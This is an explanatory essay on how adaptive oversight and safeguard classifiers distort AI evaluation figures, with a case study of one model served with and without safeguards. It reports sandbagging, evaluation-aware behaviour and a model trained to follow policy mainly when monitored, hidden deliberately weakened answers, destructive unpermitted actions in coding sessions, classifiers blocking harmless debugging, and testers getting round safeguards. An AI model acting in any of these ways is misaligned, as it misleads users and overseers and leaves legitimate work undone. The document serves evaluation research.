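# Measuring an AI model when oversight reacts to its behavior

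## What is measured when oversight reacts to a model

Organisations that deploy AI models usually monitor what the models do. Filters screen requests, and human reviewers or other AI models check some of the output. Developers, customers and regulators judge a model by figures drawn from the resulting logs, such as the share of tasks it completed or the rate at which it broke a rule. In many deployments, the monitoring also depends on what the model has recently done. If it performs badly one week, reviewers check more of its actions, or the operator takes sensitive tasks away from it. The next week's figures then reflect both the model and the new arrangements, so anyone who attributes them to the model alone can judge it too favourably or too harshly.

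This kind of adaptive oversight is common and mostly sensible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), for example, gives a template for supervising clinical AI that combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or software updates. But such oversight creates a measurement problem, and economists described a version of that problem decades before anyone deployed a language model.

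### Capability, propensity and the record

A model's capability is what it can do on a given kind of task when it tries and nothing restricts it. Its propensity is how often it does a given thing, such as breaking a rule, when it has the opportunity. Logs contain recorded performance, not capability or propensity. Recorded performance is the score, success rate or incident rate measured under whatever oversight was in force. The oversight setting is how closely someone watches the model and which tasks it may do at a given moment.

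*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Either the model or the setup around it can cause a gap between the two. In 2026, one Anthropic model scored differently under two sets of safeguards.

Propensity is harder to measure than capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual practice of reporting one aggregate rate, because that rate depends on the mix of situations in the test and can confuse a tendency with a lack of ability or with a refusal mechanism. The rate also depends on the test conditions. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models filled in records from fixed facts. Under the ordinary filing rule, the models distorted 1.2% of records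 on average. When the prompt replaced that rule with an internal one that led to a false record if followed, the average rose to 24.8%. Inability does not explain the rise, since 94.5% of runs under the ordinary rule ended in a faithful record. The paper concludes that such a rate is "a property of a model under a condition", and the oversight setting is one of those conditions.

With adaptive oversight, that condition keeps changing, partly because of the model's own behavior. Reviewers and filters catch some of what the model does wrong, and the operator adjusts the setting in response. The new setting determines which tasks the model receives next, how much of its work anyone checks and what happens to output that looks bad, all of which shape the next set of figures. A change in the model therefore affects the logged figures both directly and through the oversight, and the two effects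 can cancel out.

### Four ways the setting changes the number

A short formula shows where the setting enters. Divide the incoming tasks into kinds, and for each kind let s be its share of the total, a the fraction the monitor allows the model to do, p the model's propensity to break a rule on it under the current setting, r the fraction of violations that an intervention removes before they count, and d the fraction of the remainder that reviewers detect. The recorded violation rate is then

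R = Σ s·a·p·(1 − r)·d ÷ Σ s·a

with both sums running over the kinds of task. An analyst usually wants p. Oversight can change a, d and r without touching the model, and it can change p too.

Operators mostly withhold tasks they think are dangerous or difficult, so withholding tends to lower the recorded incident rate and raise the recorded success rate. The direction reverses if the filter works poorly and removes harmless tasks, or if the log counts withheld tasks as failures.

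Closer review usually raises d, which increases the incident rate and lowers the success rate, because reviewers find flaws in work that would earlier have passed. The measured rates also depend on which items are reviewed. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives an example where 2% of a deployment's items are defective. A review sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items has defects in a third of its cases, so its raw rate must be reweighted to the natural mix before it says much about the deployment. More review does not always find more flaws. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labeled 125 coding-agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Safety peaked when the system sent people only some of the actions, because reviewers tire. An operator who responds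 to an incident by sending everything to the same few reviewers could therefore detect less.

Some interventions repair or replace the output. A reviewer corrects the model's code before it goes out, or a fallback, usually a weaker model, answers the flagged request. If the log records only the final result, repair raises the success rate and lowers the incident rate, though a fallback that can't handle the task can lower the success rate. The same success rate can reflect quite different amounts of help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so the first needed about a third more human checking.

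Finally, the model may act differently because someone is watching, which changes p itself. This usually lowers the rate of visible violations, but the evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. When Qi and colleagues told their models that they were in an evaluation, average distortion in one version of the record-filling task, where the models worked with tools, fell from 32.4% to 25.4%. Few of the individual comparisons were distinguishable from chance, and nearly all the decreases varied between repeats. The same notice made six of the seven models do slightly worse on hazardous questions relative to harmless ones, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. That drop is not evidence of safety, because the model may be hiding what it knows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models behave when they recognise a probable test, also calls the evidence mixed, though it includes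 experiments in which that recognition caused more refusals or fewer covert actions. A model can also be built to show a much larger gap. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes one that followed company policy far more often under monitoring than without it.

### A rate that stays at 2%

Suppose a model receives 1,000 tasks a week, half of them low-risk and half high-risk, and reviewers catch every violation. The model breaks a rule on 1% of the low-risk tasks and 3% of the high-risk ones, so the recorded rate is 2%. An update then doubles the model's propensity to break a rule on each kind of task. The monitor reacts by withholding all high-risk tasks.

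| | Low-risk tasks | High-risk tasks | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5 violations in 500 | 15 violations in 500 | 20 in 1,000 = 2% |
| After, high-risk tasks withheld | 10 violations in 500 | none done | 10 in 500 = 2% |
| After, had nothing been withheld | 10 violations in 500 | 30 violations in 500 | 40 in 1,000 = 4% |

The recorded rate is unchanged and the number of incidents has halved, so a dashboard of weekly counts would show an improvement. If a fallback model did the 500 withheld tasks without a violation and the operator kept them in the denominator, the rate would also fall, to 1%. The recorded rate stays at exactly 2% only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the monitor had let half of the high-risk tasks through, the recorded rate would have risen to 3.3%, correctly showing an increase but still falling short of 4%.

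Comparing only the low-risk tasks shows the change, from 1% to 2%, because the model did those tasks in both weeks under the same review. This comparison gives no information about the high-risk tasks, where the propensity could have risen tenfold or fallen to zero without changing the log. It also requires "low-risk" to mean the same thing in both weeks. If the monitor starts classifying borderline tasks as high-risk, the remaining low-risk tasks are less risky on average, and the comparison understates the change.

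The error can also run the other way. If reviewers catch only half of the original model's violations, its true rate of 2% is recorded as 1%, or 10 in 1,000 tasks. If the reviewers then work harder after a scare and catch every violation, the recorded rate doubles to 2% although the model has not changed. Looking only at low-risk tasks does not help here, because their recorded rate also doubles, from 0.5% to 1%. The analyst needs an estimate of how much the reviewers missed before the scare. Statistical corrections exist for several problems of this kind, but each requires some information about how the oversight worked.

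Success scores have the same weakness. Psychometricians often model the chance of success on a task as σ(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's capability, b is the difficulty of the task and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model with θ = 1 succeeds on 73% of tasks of difficulty 0 and 27% of tasks of difficulty 2, so it scores 50% on an equal mix of the two. If its capability falls to 0 and overseers withhold the harder tasks, it still scores 50%, even though it has become much weaker.

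### Friedman's thermostat

In these examples, the oversight cancels the change in the model by coincidence. When the operator aims to hold a rate steady, the cancelling becomes systematic. Economists call this Milton Friedman's thermostat.

Friedman himself used the image for a different purpose, to describe how the American central bank had learned to offset disturbances. In a newspaper article, *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), he compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of a room with a fairly good one. While the velocity of money (the rate at which it changes hands) was rising from 1988 to 1997, the bank held monetary growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell, it let growth rise to 7.5%.

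Others drew the statistical lesson. The blog post *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes the best-known version, by the economist Nick Rowe. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more oil on colder days, and the rooms stay at one temperature. Oil use therefore has a strong negative correlation with the temperature outside and no correlation with the temperature inside. Two econometricians study these data, conclude that burning oil has no effect on the warmth of the house, and switch off the furnace.

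Let the room temperature be P = O + D, where O is the heating and D is the outside disturbance. A perfect controller holds P at a target R, so O = R − D. The heating then exactly offsets changes in the disturbance, and P is constant, so it correlates with nothing. Real controllers come close to this. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple one and found a correlation of only 0.002 between its output and the variable it controlled, although the output directly drives that variable. The correlation between the output and the disturbance, which have no direct link, was −0.999.

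Rowe's 2012 post, a long passage of which Durusau (2012) reproduced in *…Milton Friedman's thermostat [Perils of Observation]*, retells the story with a driver who keeps a steady speed over hills. Putting both the gas pedal and the slope into a regression does not separate their effects, because the two are perfectly correlated. Finding a worse driver does not help either, because the remaining variation in speed then comes from the driver's own errors. The correlation between gas and speed can even have the wrong sign. If the driver presses the pedal too little on every hill, more gas goes with less speed in the data.

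Goldfeld and Blinder (1972) had worked out the consequence for economic policy forty years earlier in *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*. In a simple regression, a government that stabilises the economy well will typically appear to have very little effect on it, while one that stabilises it badly will appear to have a large effect. The estimate mixes the strength of the policy with the skill behind it, and separating them requires outside knowledge of one or the other.

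For an AI model, the propensity to break rules corresponds to the weather, oversight to the furnace, and the recorded incident rate to the room temperature. A flat incident rate under responsive oversight is therefore weak evidence that the model has stayed the same. An analyst who finds as many incidents in weeks of tight monitoring as in weeks of loose monitoring can't conclude that the monitoring is useless, and removing it for that reason would repeat the econometricians' mistake with the furnace. The amount of oversight, which corresponds to the oil bill, is often a better measure of whether the model has changed. In the 2% example, the incident rate stayed constant while the share of tasks withheld rose from zero to half. Oversight is a reliable measure only while the operator keeps the same rule for tightening and loosening it, because a new manager or a new regulation can also change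 how strict it is.

The analogy is imperfect because monitors react late and in steps, so part of any change in the model usually shows up in the log. Closer review also alters the measurement itself, whereas a furnace does not change how a thermometer measures temperature. But Kennaway's solution still applies, which is to intervene by setting the controller's output by hand and seeing what happens. For a supervised model, that could mean holding the oversight setting fixed on some tasks, whatever the model has just done.

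### Deliberate underperformance and gamed metrics

Sandbagging can also separate a score from what it should measure. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities. In the experiment, one team trained five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which showed that they still had the ability. A second team, which did not have the password, had to identify the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

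In the thermostat problem, the model may be performing as well as it can on every task. Oversight distorts the measurement by changing which tasks the model gets, who checks them and what happens to the output. A safeguards-off evaluation, which tests the model with its blocking and fallback systems disabled, removes that distortion but does not address sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The two problems overlap when a model performs worse because it detects oversight. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs, so an analyst cannot assume that a model is always performing as well as it can.

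The other problem is gaming, often discussed as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops working once people aim at it. Jarmak describes how a proxy score typically keeps rising after the quality it stood for has peaked. Gaming requires a person or a training process that selects for the number, and nothing in the 2% example does. The monitor prevents harm by withholding dangerous tasks, and the rate loses its meaning as a side effect. Both problems can occur at once, however. If a company pays its safety team to keep the incident rate below 2%, the team can meet the target by withholding more tasks each time the model gets worse.

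## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under different safeguards

The effect of an oversight setting is easiest to see when the model stays the same. Two products that the AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, nearly meet this condition. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organisations that defend important software, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on both products, reports scores for both on several of the same tests. If Anthropic ran the tests the same way on both, any difference beyond chance comes from the safeguards.

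### How a flagged request reaches another model

Fable 5's new safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe checks the model's internal activations on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block it.

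The next step depends on how the user reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to the company's most recent Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, returns a refusal with a category attached by default, but developers can choose to have a fallback model answer instead. The same question to "Fable 5" can therefore produce an answer from the new model, an answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal.

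Anthropic said in its launch announcement that fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. That figure is an average across all uses of the model. Benchmarks contain much more science and security than ordinary use, and the people who ran them recorded much higher fallback rates.

The classifiers also often act in the middle of a task, in response to what the model has done so far, so oversight adapts within a single task. In ExploitBench, a model must build working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 Fable 5 runs on this benchmark, after 27 turns on average. Whether a run is diverted depends partly on how the model does the work, so the undiverted runs are not a random sample.

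### The paired scores

The System Card's summary gives scores for both products on four tests. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified consist of real software problems, OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a computer through its graphical interface, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5's loss against Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
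| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 | 0.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 |

The safeguards made almost no difference on SWE-bench Pro, where Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below Mythos 5. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 11.1 points on this benchmark, so frequent fallbacks to Opus 4.8 would have lowered Fable 5's score noticeably. If performance on the diverted trials dropped by the same 11.1 points on average, diverting about 3% of trials would explain the whole 0.3-point difference, which could easily be chance.

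Terminal-Bench is different. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 then finished the task. Suppose the safeguards had no effect on the other trials. Write q for the diverted share, m for Mythos 5's success rate on the trials that the classifiers would divert, and h for the success rate when Fable 5 hands those trials to Opus 4.8. The overall loss is then

88.0 − 84.3 = q·(m − h), so m − h = 3.7 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 17.7 points.

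Across the whole test, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points. If the classifiers had picked trials at random, each diverted trial would have scored about that much lower on average, and Fable 5 would have lost 1.1 points overall and scored 86.9. The actual loss was larger, which suggests that the classifiers divert the tasks on which the two models differ most. Fable 5's overall lead of 1.6 points over Opus 4.8 also suggests this. If Opus 4.8 does as well after a handover as it does from a fresh start, all of that lead comes from the 79.1% of trials that Fable 5 finished alone. Fable 5 would then lead by about 2 points on those trials, compared with Mythos 5's 5.3 points across the whole test.

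The calculation depends on assumptions that could fail. The undisturbed trials probably went as they would have for Mythos 5, since both products ran on the same weights with the same testing software and effort setting. The handover is more of a problem, because Opus 4.8 takes over a half-finished task and may benefit from Fable 5's work or get stuck in an approach it would not have chosen. The 18 points are therefore the loss from a handover, which may not equal the difference between the two models on those tasks.

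Sampling error matters more than either. Each model made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 trials. About 93 of Fable 5's trials ended with Opus 4.8, and the loss of 3.7 points equals about 16 successes. If all the trials are independent, the difference between the two overall scores has a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from −0.8 to 8.2. Dividing by 0.209, the share of Fable 5's trials that were diverted, gives an interval from −4 to 39 points for the loss on those trials. The figures are therefore compatible with no loss and with a loss twice the estimate. Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow this range, since both attempted the same tasks, but that requires the results for each task.

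The security tests provide better evidence that the classifiers catch the tasks with the widest gap. When Anthropic asked models to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, explaining that the classifiers fire so consistently that its results nearly match those of Opus 4.8. In a separate set of runs for the launch announcement, Anthropic let the classifiers block requests without any fallback, and Fable 5 made no progress on the security tasks. The same weights can therefore succeed at this kind of work in almost 90% of trials, about 10%, or none, depending on the oversight setting.

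### What outside evaluators counted

Mythos 5 was not on general sale, so independent testers could not repeat Anthropic's paired comparison. They had to test Fable 5 and decide what to do when it refused.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models and that tested Fable 5 before its release, let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged requests and counted those answers as Fable 5's. Scored this way, Fable 5 ranked first on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with 64.9. The fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On one component, the expert-level question set Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with 9% of the questions diverted. Its accuracy on the questions it kept was therefore between 48%, if Opus 4.8 answered every diverted question correctly, and 58%, if Opus 4.8 answered them all wrongly. A blended score is thus still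 fairly informative about the model when the fallback share is known and small, even without a record of which model answered each question.

When a test has many flagged questions, the score depends heavily on how refusals are counted. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Vals AI, another independent tester, reports that the API refused so many biology and security questions that the firm ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. With this setup, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Vals AI also calculated scores that count each refusal as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, that rule cut the GPQA result to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The firm's overall index only fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over many subjects can hide a large drop in one of them.

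Together, the two GPQA scores give a rough estimate of what Fable 5 knows about science, though neither measures it alone. The 37.6-point difference between them comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports a score of 92.42% for that model. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the diverted questions as on the rest, it would have received around 41% of the test, and Fable 5 would have answered about 94% of the remaining questions correctly. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5.

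Diverting two-fifths of the GPQA questions lowered Fable 5's score by about one point, while diverting one-fifth of the Terminal-Bench trials lowered it by 3.7 points. The comparison is rough because Vals AI ran one test and Anthropic ran the other. The loss equals the diverted share multiplied by the gap between the two models on the diverted tasks, and on GPQA there is hardly any gap. A blended score can therefore be a good guide to the stronger model even when the fallback handles many of the tasks, provided the fallback is not much worse at them. The 55.56% score is badly wrong as an estimate of capability, but it is exactly what a customer gets when asking graduate-level science questions through the API with the default settings.

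A tester can end up with the harsher rule by accident. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure. The software can halt a test when the model refuses, and it can record which model produced each response. But when a fallback model answers, the API does not report which classifier fired, so a tester who wants to know whether biology or cybersecurity caused the diversions has to run the test without fallbacks. The fallback option also works only through Anthropic's own API, and the software ignores it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

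The reported results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step agent tasks, are hard to reconcile. Its evaluators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task and recorded this in a separate log event, and they sorted the tasks by whether a switch had occurred. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, that the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over, and that the combined rate was 22.0%. It also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, which does not match the other figures. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the combined rate would be 21.0%, and a combined rate of 22.0% requires a diverted share of about 15%. The 35% may count refusals differently, or the combined rate may weight the tasks unequally. In either case, the 35% is unsuitable for a calculation like the one for Terminal-Bench.

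The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% does not measure how much a diversion lowers the pass rate, because the diverted tasks were different tasks. The evaluators sensibly checked how other models did on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of them and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the whole test, so the tasks Fable 5 kept were not unusually easy, at least for GPT-5.5. But if the classifiers react to the steps a model takes, the undiverted attempts are partly those in which Fable 5 happened to choose an innocent-looking route. Comparing models on the same tasks does not correct for that bias.

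Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on running a simulated vending-machine business, triggered no fallbacks when testing Fable 5, so Anthropic treats the results as those of the underlying model. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all prompts to be retained for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

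### The safeguards after launch

All these scores date from the first days after the release. Anthropic then changed the safeguards repeatedly, and each change could alter some of Fable 5's scores even though the model's weights stayed the same.

The first change was to a restriction that users could not see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. By June 11 it had revised the System Card, which now describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

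The hidden restriction was much worse for measurement than the visible fallback, even though it affected a tiny share of traffic. A tester who gave Fable 5 a set of problems about training infrastructure could have triggered the restriction on most of them, and would have recorded low scores for Fable 5 with nothing in the log to explain them. With a visible fallback, the tester can at least separate the fallback answers from the rest. Scores on other subjects should have been the same under both arrangements.

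American export controls led Anthropic to suspend both products on June 12, after researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

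Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, tested Fable 5 before and after its return. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the June version scored 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, on the company's software engineering test. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% after the return. If the second score has a similar margin, the margin on the difference is almost 9 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the 10.7-point drop.

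The loss was largest on observability tasks, in which the model diagnoses faults from the logs and other data of a running system. The score on these tasks fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while the score on tasks that involve building and connecting systems fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%. On Mercor's separate test of office work in law, banking and consulting, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A model that had become worse in general would probably have declined more evenly, so a classifier that catches debugging is a far better explanation. This also means that the loss fell on legitimate work, since Anthropic later listed debugging and log analysis among the harmless uses that it does not intend its classifiers to block.

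Mercor's comparison has weaknesses. The firm ran the first test before the launch, possibly under different safeguards from those the public got, and it reported the June score on office work as 45.0% in its first article and 43.6% in its second. The 19-point drop on observability is also surprisingly large. Opus 4.8 had trailed Fable 5 by 26 points on those tasks in June, so if each diverted task fell to Opus 4.8's average level, the classifier would have had to divert about three-quarters of them to cause the drop. It may have done so, or a handover in the middle of a diagnosis may lower the score by more than the average gap between the models, as may have happened on Terminal-Bench.

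Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork would now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a fallback model. The GPQA figures suggest that scores counting refusals as failures could rise steeply, perhaps by tens of points, while scores that include fallback answers would hardly change, because Opus 4.8 was already answering those questions nearly as well as Fable 5. Scores on tests of professional drug or virus research should change less under either scoring rule, since Anthropic kept most of that work behind the classifier, and software scores should not change at all.

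By then the fallback was a different model, Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. A diverted request no longer gets a generally weaker answer, and on some tests it could get a better one. If Fable 5's score on a coding test rose that month, the improvement might come entirely from Opus 5. The change affects only scores that include fallback answers, on tests where the classifiers fire. It may not apply to the API, because UK AISI's documentation lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted API fallback for Fable 5. A tester using the API and a customer using the app could then be getting answers from different pairs of models.

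Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and its safeguards still visibly affected its results. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes running the model with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if every attempt that used a fallback counts as a failure. Fallbacks were used in 23 of the 267 attempts. The two scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 assisted attempts succeeded (70%), while Fable 5.1 succeeded in 86% of the attempts it made alone. Again, this gap does not measure how much weaker the fallback models are, because the classifiers determined which attempts involved a fallback.

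Other testers found that the boundary had moved unevenly. The bioinformatics company LatchBio reported that Fable 5.1 still refused many biology tasks, including harmless ones. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, the refusals usually came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Fable 5.1 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. It solved 58 of 63 runs, and they noted that it "does security work now". Comparing version 5 with version 5.1 does not isolate the effect of changed safeguards, because a new version can also have new weights. Vals AI's two scores for version 5.1 avoid this problem because both come from the same runs.

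### Safeguards-off scores and scores as served

Turning the safeguards on or off changes these results so much that it matters which ones a developer publishes. Anthropic used both kinds and chose between them by context. For cybersecurity, it reported only Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, because the underlying model's capability matters most to its risk assessment and because Mythos 5's users have the model without those safeguards.

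The argument for this choice is that safeguards can fail. Within a few hours, testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a technique that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive security. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic also judged that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, in which case the classifiers would not get in the way. A safeguards-off score estimates what such an attacker could obtain, and it does not change when the company adjusts a classifier.

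Results from Mythos 5 can still understate the model's capability, because the model itself was trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without that training, for several of its biological weapons tests. Even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions.

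A customer has little use for a score that the public product cannot reach. A hospital that wants help with toxicology, or a company that wants help debugging its servers, should look at results for Fable 5 as Anthropic serves it, through the app or API it plans to use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes further and argues that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, because testing without the classifiers measures a model the public cannot use, and testing with them measures a system that keeps changing.

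Both observations are right, but "impossible" is too strong. A score for the model as served is a good measurement of the product at that time if it is reported with the date, the fallback rule and the share of diverted tasks. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to track the weights, for instance by reading Mercor's July result as a sign that the model got worse. The reverse mistake is to assume that a customer will get Mythos 5's score. Vals AI publishes results both with fallback answers and with refusals counted as failures. This takes almost no extra work, since one set of runs yields both, and it supplied most of the data needed for the GPQA calculation above.

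### Whose propensity is it?

The same choice arises for propensity. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. Accordingly, most of the alignment tests in the System Card examine Mythos 5 without external safeguards. That is a sound way to study the weights. A person who uses Fable 5, however, sometimes talks to Opus 4.8, so the behavior they encounter comes from a mixture of two models. If w is the share of requests that the classifiers divert, the rate of some bad behavior among Fable 5's users is

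p(Fable 5) = (1 − w)·p(Mythos 5 on the requests it keeps) + w·p(Opus 4.8 on the requests it receives).

The weight w depends on the user. In ordinary use, fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback, so the mixture is nearly all Mythos 5. When someone tries to misuse the model, Opus 4.8's share can be much larger.

Anthropic examined the second situation in a small set of tests with the safeguards on. An investigator, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training against harmful requests, tried to get each model to cooperate with misuse. It ran about 440 investigations per model, with at most 50 actions in each. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 all ran behind the classifiers in use in early June. Flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead, which happened in more than half of the conversations. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the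 other recent models.

The formula can give this lower result even though Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally susceptible to misuse in the main tests without external safeguards, because it averages their rates over different requests. The classifiers send the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, which may be more inclined to refuse them or less able to help with them, and leave Mythos 5 with milder ones. The interruptions may also have used up some of the investigator's 50 actions. Anthropic's published results do not separate these explanations. They support a claim about the product as it stood in early June, under one kind of pressure, but do not show that the weights are any safer than the main tests found.

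Besides the classifiers, the system prompt also affects how the model behaves. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time and Fable 5 58%, each with a margin of 14 points. With the same weights, Fable 5's rate rose to 96% when Anthropic added its consumer app's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Someone who uses Fable 5 through the API without those instructions gets the lower rate.

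The safeguards have almost no effect on some behavior. Anthropic found Mythos 5 more prone than Opus 4.8 to destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files or altering a production database without permission. Fable 5's classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, and a careless deletion during ordinary programming doesn't involve one. In these cases w is probably close to zero, so Fable 5's users get nearly all of Mythos 5's propensity for such actions. The damage is limited mainly by how closely the user is watching.

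## Coding agents whose users change how closely they watch

Users of a coding agent choose how closely to watch it, and many change that choice as they gain experience. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked permission by default before most actions, such as editing a file or running a command. A user could turn off these permission requests and could interrupt the agent at any time. If the user's trust depends on how well the agent has done recently, this is adaptive oversight, but the user's rule for adjusting it is unwritten.

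### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. Data from the company's API cover many customers' agents, but only as separate actions that Anthropic cannot join into sessions. The trends over time and with users' experience therefore come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions.

One measure is the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, without the jumps Anthropic would expect if better models were the only cause.

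Two other measures rise with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

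The study covers one company's models, and its Claude Code data are overwhelmingly about software. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions, so Claude judged how hard tasks were, whether they succeeded and why people interrupted.

Turn length and interruption rate depend on the user as much as on the agent. Someone who trusts the agent gives it bigger tasks and waits longer before stepping in. Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves in 14%.

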